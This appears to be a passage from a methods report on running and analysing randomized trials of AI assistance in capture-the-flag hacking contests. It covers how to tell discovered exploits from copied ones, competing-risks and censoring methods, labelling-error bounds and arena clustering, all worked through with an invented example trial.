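Several ordinary events can make the wrong team look like the discoverer. For example, a search for stolen flags can miss encoded ones, so the next team to use the exploit may appear to be the first. Organizers can instead match flag submissions with a log on each service's machine that records which process read the flag and when. In 2016, Nunes and colleagues were planning their own contest and especially wanted to collect data from the machines.

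A connection that contains a visible flag may not contain the exploit. When Yam looked for blue-lotus' first imap exploit, the software returned a series of ordinary commands, including one that printed the flag. The team had broken in earlier and was using that access, so Yam had to search the traffic by hand for the attack itself.

Lost packets cause a similar error. Yam found attacks in one team's recordings that were missing from the other team's, perhaps because the recording system was overloaded. The organizers should compare both teams' recordings of every connection. If the recordings have a gap before a team's first success, an empty exposure list is not enough to justify the label "found", but a dated working exploit still is.

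The sender's address can also point to the wrong team if the attacker has a tool like ppp's for attacking through other teams' machines. Flag submissions help identify the real attacker, because that team wants the points for itself. The organizers can also check whether the apparent attacker received instructions from another team just before the attack.

Some exploits may travel between teams without passing through the services. In the 2014 traffic, Yam saw hitcon try to break into a computer on another team's network, apparently without success. Computers belonging to hackingforchimac and mslc also exchanged a large amount of data that looked like file sharing. Yam could not tell whether one team had broken into the other or the two were cooperating. Organizers should record traffic between players' own computers too, and forbid attacks on them.

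Conversely, a team that discovers an exploit but holds it back can look like a copier. While it waits, a rival may find the same flaw and attack, so the team receives a working exploit before its own first success. Only its saved code or a sealed report can then show that it already had one.

### One case, step by step

Suppose Team F and Team G have the same AI system. They play in five-minute rounds, and traffic captures arrive three rounds late. Team F first steals a flag from a train-ticket service in round 20, by attacking Team G. Team G receives the capture of that attack in round 23, opens it in round 24 and first steals a flag from the same service in round 31.

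Team F's exploit works on an unpatched copy of the service, and Team G opened that exploit seven rounds before its own first success. No other working exploit had reached Team G, but it is still unclear whether Team G copied Team F's.

Team F's and Team G's exploits are very similar, but 14 of the organizers' 40 working exploits from isolated runs of the AI system are at least as close to Team F's as Team G's is. The chance of such a match without copying is therefore about 37 percent. Team G's attack also returns fresh session labels, so it contains no marker from Team F's connection.

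The service has two known flaws, one in its login and one in its refunds. Both exploits work when the organizers repair only the login, and both fail when they repair only the refunds, so both exploits use the refund flaw. The provisional label is "unknown".

The labellers then read the logs. In round 15, a Team G player asked the AI system what would happen if a customer requested a refund for a negative number of tickets. The team saved a script in round 18, but it produced only an error. A new version reached the organizers' server in round 22, and it printed the flag when the labellers ran it on an unpatched copy of the service. Team G spent the time until round 31 patching its own service. The labellers chose the label "found" because the team had a working exploit one round before the capture arrived.

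Team F's code history contains a working version of the exploit from round 19, so Team F found it three rounds before the other team. Both teams still count as discoverers.

Slightly different logs would have changed the label. If the version from round 22 had still failed and one from round 26 had worked, with no trace of Team F's attack in the code or the chat, the label would have stayed "unknown". If a player had pasted the recorded attack into the chat in round 25 and used the AI system's edited version, the label would have been "copied", even though Team G had been looking in the right place for almost an hour. With only the network traffic, a labeller would have seen that Team G had been exposed to the attack and had a near-identical exploit for the same bug, and would quite likely have labelled a real discovery a copy.

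## Analysing results when some exploits were copied

Once every case has a label, the researcher can compare the two groups. Suppose 40 teams play a six-hour game in four arenas, each with five assisted and five unassisted teams. One service has a single flaw, and the teams' results on it are as follows.

| Outcome | Assisted (of 20) | Unassisted (of 20) | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Found | 9 | 4 | +25 points |
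| Copied | 5 | 7 | −10 points |
| Unknown | 2 | 2 | 0 points |
| Failed | 4 | 7 | −15 points |

In all, 80 percent of assisted teams and 65 percent of unassisted teams broke the service, a gain of 15 points in successes. The gain in confirmed discoveries was 25 points. The gain in successes was 10 points smaller because assisted teams copied exploits less often.

In medical research, a composite endpoint is an outcome that combines several events. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* warns that a composite endpoint can mislead unless researchers also analyze each event separately, particularly when the treatment affects the events in opposite directions. AI assistance does that here by increasing discovery and reducing copying.

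The four unknown cases could change the result. If both assisted unknowns were copies and both unassisted ones were discoveries, the discovery rates would be 45 and 30 percent, a difference of 15 points. If the reverse were true, they would be 55 and 20 percent, a difference of 35 points. As long as the other labels are right, the true difference between these two groups is between 15 and 35 points.

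Those bounds do not account for chance. With 20 independent teams in each group, an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval for the 25-point difference runs from about −3 to 53 points. Allowing for the unknown labels as well widens it to roughly −15 to 63.

A researcher could instead divide the unknown cases in the same proportions as the labelled successes, which gives a gain of 28 points. *On Testing Dependence between Time to Failure and Cause of Failure* (Dewan and Kulathinal, 2007) considers similar data, in which every failure has a recorded time but some have no recorded cause. Dividing the cases this way assumes that the unknown ones resemble the labelled ones, but labellers probably left them unknown because they were unusual, so the bounds are safer as the main result.

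### Why copiers have to stay in the analysis

Leaving out the teams that copied and comparing the rest can produce a gain where none exists. In the invented trial, 9 of the remaining 15 assisted teams and 4 of the remaining 13 unassisted teams found the flaw, a gain of 29 points.

Suppose an AI system helps teams copy exploits but not find flaws. In a trial with 20 assisted and 20 unassisted teams, six teams in each group find the flaw. Another ten assisted teams and four unassisted teams copy an exploit. If the analysis excludes the copiers, six of the remaining ten assisted teams (60 percent) and six of the remaining 16 unassisted teams (38 percent) found the flaw. The AI system then appears to improve discovery by more than 20 percentage points, although it has no effect on discovery.

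Teams copy exploits after being randomly assigned to groups, and the AI system affects which teams copy. Excluding the teams that copied therefore removes ten teams that found no exploits themselves from one group, but only four from the other.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that this kind of error can be of any size and in either direction. In their experiment, they told some participants that Donald Trump had named a state judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping the judge by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among participants who afterwards placed the judge close to their own politics, the news appeared to raise support by 0.26 points. The news had made the judge seem more conservative, so the participants who felt close to her were more conservative in the group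 that was told than in the group that wasn't.

Such mistakes are common even among specialists. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experiments from three leading political science journals and found that 47 percent had selected cases or adjusted results using a variable the treatment could have changed.

Researchers running trials of AI help face the same temptation when unassisted participants secretly use AI. This may happen often. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* reports that in mental health trials, typically about one in eight people in the comparison group received the treatment. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had worked on trials of AI help, and the remedies they collected include removing participants who break the rules. But rule-breakers probably differ from other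 participants, and assisted participants have no reason to break this rule, so removing offenders would change only the unassisted group.

The usual approach is to compare teams by the group the lottery assigned them to, whatever they did later. Trial statisticians call this intention-to-treat analysis. Both *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* and *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* (Dodd, White and Williamson, 2017) support it as the main analysis.

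A researcher who also wants to estimate the effect of actually using AI can rescale the result instead of excluding anyone. If all 20 assisted teams used AI and two of the unassisted teams did so secretly, the groups differed in use by 90 percentage points. Dividing 25 points by 0.9 gives about 28 points. Dodd and colleagues describe a related calculation for a trial of vitamin A in Indonesian villages, where a fifth of the children assigned the supplement never received it. The estimated reduction in infant deaths was about 40 percent from being assigned the supplement, but over 70 percent for children who would take it if offered. The calculation is less reliable in a mixed arena because it assumes that the lottery affects a team only through that team's own use of AI.

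Participants may also exclude themselves. When the evaluation group METR (2026) surveyed developers in its trial of AI coding help, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. This is one reason METR thinks its estimate probably understates the benefit. In a hacking trial, unassisted teams might give up on a service or go home early. The researcher should still count these teams and, if their results are missing, calculate bounds as for the unknown labels.

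### What a copier might have found later

Counting only confirmed discoveries as successes keeps all 40 teams in the analysis but groups copiers with the teams that failed. This is correct for measuring how many teams found the flaw themselves, but not for estimating the share p defined earlier, which also includes copiers that would have found the flaw if no exploit had reached them.

Without further assumptions, the trial provides very little information about this second quantity. The assisted rate could be anywhere from 45 percent, if none of the copiers and unknowns would have found the flaw without exposure, to 80 percent, if all of them would have. The unassisted rate could likewise be anywhere from 20 to 65 percent. The gain could therefore be anywhere from −20 to +60 percentage points, even assuming that every team that failed would also have failed without exposure.

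Medical statisticians face a similar difficulty when patients can die of several causes. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, define a competing event as one that makes the event of interest impossible. For example, a man who dies of heart disease can no longer die of prostate cancer. Exposure is a competing event for a team's own discovery, because a team that has received a working exploit for the service's only flaw can no longer discover that flaw without a rival's help.

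Suppose the organizers release traffic captures every two hours. The table tracks the teams that have neither found the flaw nor received an exploit. Unknown cases count as exposed, as do a few teams that received an exploit but couldn't use it.

| Period | Assisted: searching | Assisted: found | Assisted: exposed at end | Unassisted: searching | Unassisted: found | Unassisted: exposed at end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
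| Hours 1–2 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Hours 3–4 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Hours 5–6 | 5 | 2 | – | 5 | 1 | – |

### Counting discoveries before exposure

The simpler method divides the number of teams that found the flaw before exposure by the total number of teams in the group. Statisticians call the result the cumulative incidence. Here it is 9/20 in one group and 4/20 in the other, so the gain is again 25 percentage points.

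Young and colleagues show that random assignment is enough to give this comparison a causal meaning if researchers know every participant's outcome. However, they assume that participants are independent, so in a contest the result applies only to games with a similar mix of opponents.

The comparison can be misleading because it includes any effect of AI on exposure. Young and colleagues imagine a drug that immediately kills every patient through heart disease. None of them dies of prostate cancer, so the drug appears to protect against it. Similarly, an AI system that searched captures within seconds might expose its teams so early that few had time to find anything themselves. It would then appear to make people worse at discovery.

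They therefore suggest also reporting the effect on the competing event. In a trial they reanalyze, 26 of 125 men on high-dose estrogen died of prostate cancer, compared with 35 of 127 on a placebo. But 63 men on estrogen died of other causes, compared with 54 on the placebo. A reader who saw only the cancer deaths would judge the treatment too favorably.

In the hacking trial, 8 assisted teams and 12 unassisted teams were exposed before they found the flaw. A team that finds the flaw quickly has less time to be exposed first, so this difference doesn't show that AI kept exploits from reaching anyone. *Competing risks and the clinical community* (Koller, Raatz and colleagues, 2011) describes an imaginary drug that halves the rate of death from one disease and leaves the rate from all other causes unchanged. In this example, other causes would eventually account for a third of deaths on the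 placebo but half of deaths on the drug, because more patients survive the disease.

### Stopping the count at exposure

The alternative method treats an exposed team as if it had left the game, which statisticians call censoring. It calculates the chance of finding the flaw in each period among the teams still searching, then combines the periods. An assisted team's chance of never finding the flaw is

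15/20 × 8/10 × 3/5 = 0.36

so the estimated discovery rate is 64 percent. For unassisted teams the chance is 18/20 × 9/10 × 4/5, or about 0.65, which gives a discovery rate of 35 percent. The gain is 29 points.

This calculation, known as the Kaplan–Meier method, estimates how many teams would have found the flaw if nobody had been exposed. It assumes that exposed teams would otherwise have found the flaw at the same rate as the teams that kept searching.

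There are good reasons to doubt this. Careful teams may both open captures sooner and find flaws sooner, which would make the estimate too low. Teams that have given up on reading the code may turn to captures, which would make it too high. The method also ignores what happened after exposure. Three of the unassisted teams received a working exploit and still failed, but the calculation assigns them the same chance of discovery as everyone else.

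No test on the trial's own data can show whether the assumption holds. As *Understanding competing risks* notes, researchers generally cannot work out how the two event times depend on each other, because they never see both for the same case. Comparing teams that had similar scores in a practice game would make the assumption more plausible, though some differences between the teams would remain.

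Medical researchers often use the method without discussing this. Koller and colleagues examined 50 studies in leading journals and found problems with competing events in 35, and 24 of those had used Kaplan–Meier estimates in this way. A hacking trial should use the share found before exposure as its main result, and use the censored estimate only to show what the result would be if exposed teams were typical.

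### Easy services

Censoring is especially unreliable when a researcher pools easy and hard services. On an easy service, some teams find the flaw quickly and attack, so the other teams are soon exposed to the exploit. The cases censored early are therefore mostly ones in which the team would soon have found the flaw itself.

Suppose an AI system has no effect on discovery and only makes teams open traffic captures sooner. Each group has 100 teams, which play an easy service and a hard one for two hours. In each hour, 40 percent of the teams still searching find the easy flaw and 10 percent find the hard one. Without exposure to other teams' exploits, 64 percent would find the easy flaw and 19 percent the hard one, an average of 41.5 percent.

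The unassisted teams open no captures during the game, so the method gives the correct 41.5 percent for them. After the first hour, however, every assisted team that has not found the easy flaw opens a capture containing an exploit for it. Nobody is exposed on the hard service. Among the assisted teams, 50 of the 200 searches succeed in the first hour. Only 90 searches continue, all on the hard service, and nine of those succeed. The estimate is

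1 − (150/200 × 81/90) = 32.5 percent

The AI system appears to reduce discovery by 9 points because the calculation uses the hard service to predict what exposed teams would have done on the easy one.

Analysing each service separately removes this error. On the hard service, both groups reach 19 percent. On the easy one, both are at 40 percent after an hour, but no assisted team is still searching by then, so it is impossible to estimate how the assisted group would have done in the second hour. Separate analysis also can't correct for differences between teams on the same service, such as careful teams opening captures first.

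The simpler method also fails on the easy service, where 40 percent of assisted teams and 64 percent of unassisted teams find the flaw before exposure. The assisted teams' earlier exposure explains the entire 24-point difference. The most informative comparison is at the end of the first hour, before anyone had opened a capture, when the groups were equal. Organizers can make this comparison possible for every service by withholding all captures until a fixed time.

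A researcher should plot the times of discoveries and exposures before choosing a method. *Importance of competing risks in the analysis of anti-epileptic drug failure* points out that standard methods and those for competing events give the same results when all events of one type come after the last event of the other. If the first exposure on a service comes after the last discovery, the choice of method makes no difference. Matching results do not prove that exposed teams would have found nothing more, because on an easy service the results may match only because every team was exposed at once.

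### How wrong the labels could be

The bounds of 15 and 35 points assume that every "found" and "copied" label is correct. To check how much errors matter, let a be the share of discoveries that labellers call copies, and b the share of copies that they call discoveries. If a group has S labelled successes, of which F carry the label "found", then

corrected number of discoveries = (F − bS) ÷ (1 − a − b)

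The assisted group has F = 9 and S = 14, and the unassisted group has F = 4 and S = 11. If both error rates are 10 percent in each group, the corrected numbers are 9.5 and about 3.6, and the gain rises from 25 to 29 points. Errors that are equally common in both groups tend to make a real difference look smaller.

Labelling errors are more dangerous when their rates differ between assisted and unassisted exploits. Suppose AI systems rewrite captured exploits so thoroughly that labellers mistake 30 percent of assisted copies for discoveries, but make no other errors. Correcting for this reduces the number of assisted discoveries to about 6.9 and the gain to 14 points.

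The organizers can estimate these error rates with test cases. Before the trial, testers produce some exploits by copying and others by discovery, with and without AI, and labellers judge the records without knowing which are which. Having two people label each case is not a substitute, since both may make the same mistake.

Readers will also want to know how many labelling errors would erase the gain. If the unassisted labels are right, five of the nine assisted discoveries would have to be copies. If the unknown cases also turned out in the way least favorable to the gain, three would be enough.

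### Teams that share an arena

The confidence interval given earlier did not account for the similarity between teams in the same arena. In this trial, the researcher can calculate the gain within each of the four arenas and see how much the gains vary.

| Arena | Assisted teams that found it | Unassisted teams that found it | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60 points |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 points |
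| 3 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20 points |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 20 points |

The average is still 25 points, but a 95 percent interval based on the four arenas runs from about −15 to 65. Adding services would not solve the problem, because the same teams play all of them. A strong team may find several flaws, so 40 teams playing eight services do not provide 320 independent results. The researcher can first average each team's results across services, then compare the arenas.

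With so few arenas, the researcher can also rerun the lottery on a computer. The program keeps each team's result fixed, randomly relabels five teams in each arena as assisted, and recalculates the gain. About 17 percent of all possible lotteries produce a difference of at least 25 points in either direction, so the trial is weak evidence even if every label is right.

This test remains valid when teams affect one another, because its null hypothesis is that the lottery made no difference to anyone. A clear result would not show whether a team gained from its own AI system or lost because of a rival's. If whole arenas receive the AI system, the program has to reassign whole arenas, and the design effect described earlier applies.

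### Decisions to make before the game

Depending on the method, the same 40 teams show a gain of 15, 25, 28 or 29 points. Leaving out both the copiers and the unknown cases would give 33. A researcher who chose a method after seeing the results could present the one with the largest gain as the obvious choice, so researchers should publish a dated analysis plan before the first team plays.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers name one primary outcome and register any exclusions in advance. Here, the primary outcome could be the share of teams that find the flaw before exposure. Unknown cases would count as not found, and the bounds would always appear beside the result. Researchers should exclude a team only for facts from before the lottery, such as a failed eligibility test.

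The researcher also has to specify in the plan whether exposure begins when a capture arrives or when a team opens it. If AI makes teams open captures sooner, counting from opening will show more exposure among assisted teams even if both groups receive the same traffic. Arrival is the better choice for the main analysis when organizers release captures to everyone on a fixed schedule. It will count some discoveries as exposed even though the team had not yet opened the capture, so the researcher should repeat the analysis using opening times.

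Finally, the plan should specify when the researcher will compare the groups, how to combine results across services and arenas, and which labelling error rates to try. If the labellers make more errors on their test cases than expected, the researcher can add the higher error rates to the analysis but should still report the original version.

### Figures to report

Medical reporting advice mostly favors plain shares over model results. For example, *Clarifying the interpretation of subdistribution hazard ratios in competing-risk analyses* recommends giving the probability of each event at fixed times. *Methods of competing risks analysis of end-stage renal disease and mortality* recommends presenting results for the competing events as well as the event of interest. The table lists what a report on the hacking trial should include, with the invented results.

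| Figure | Result in the invented trial |
|---|---|
| Teams assigned, playing and analyzed in each group, with reasons for any losses | 20 at every stage in both groups |
| Found, copied, unknown and failed | Assisted 9, 5, 2, 4; unassisted 4, 7, 2, 7 |
| Gain in confirmed discovery, with bounds for unknown cases | 25 points (15 to 35) |
| 95 percent interval that allows for arenas | About −15 to 65 points |
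| Gain in each arena | 60, 0, 20 and 20 points |
| Gain in raw success | 15 points |
| Found by the first release of captures | Assisted 5 of 20; unassisted 2 of 20 |
| Exposed before discovery by the end of hour 4 | Assisted 8 of 20; unassisted 12 of 20 |
| Gain if exposed teams were typical of those still searching | 29 points |
| Gain if 30 percent of assisted copies passed as discoveries | 14 points |
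| Assisted discoveries that would have to be copies to erase the gain | 5 of 9 |
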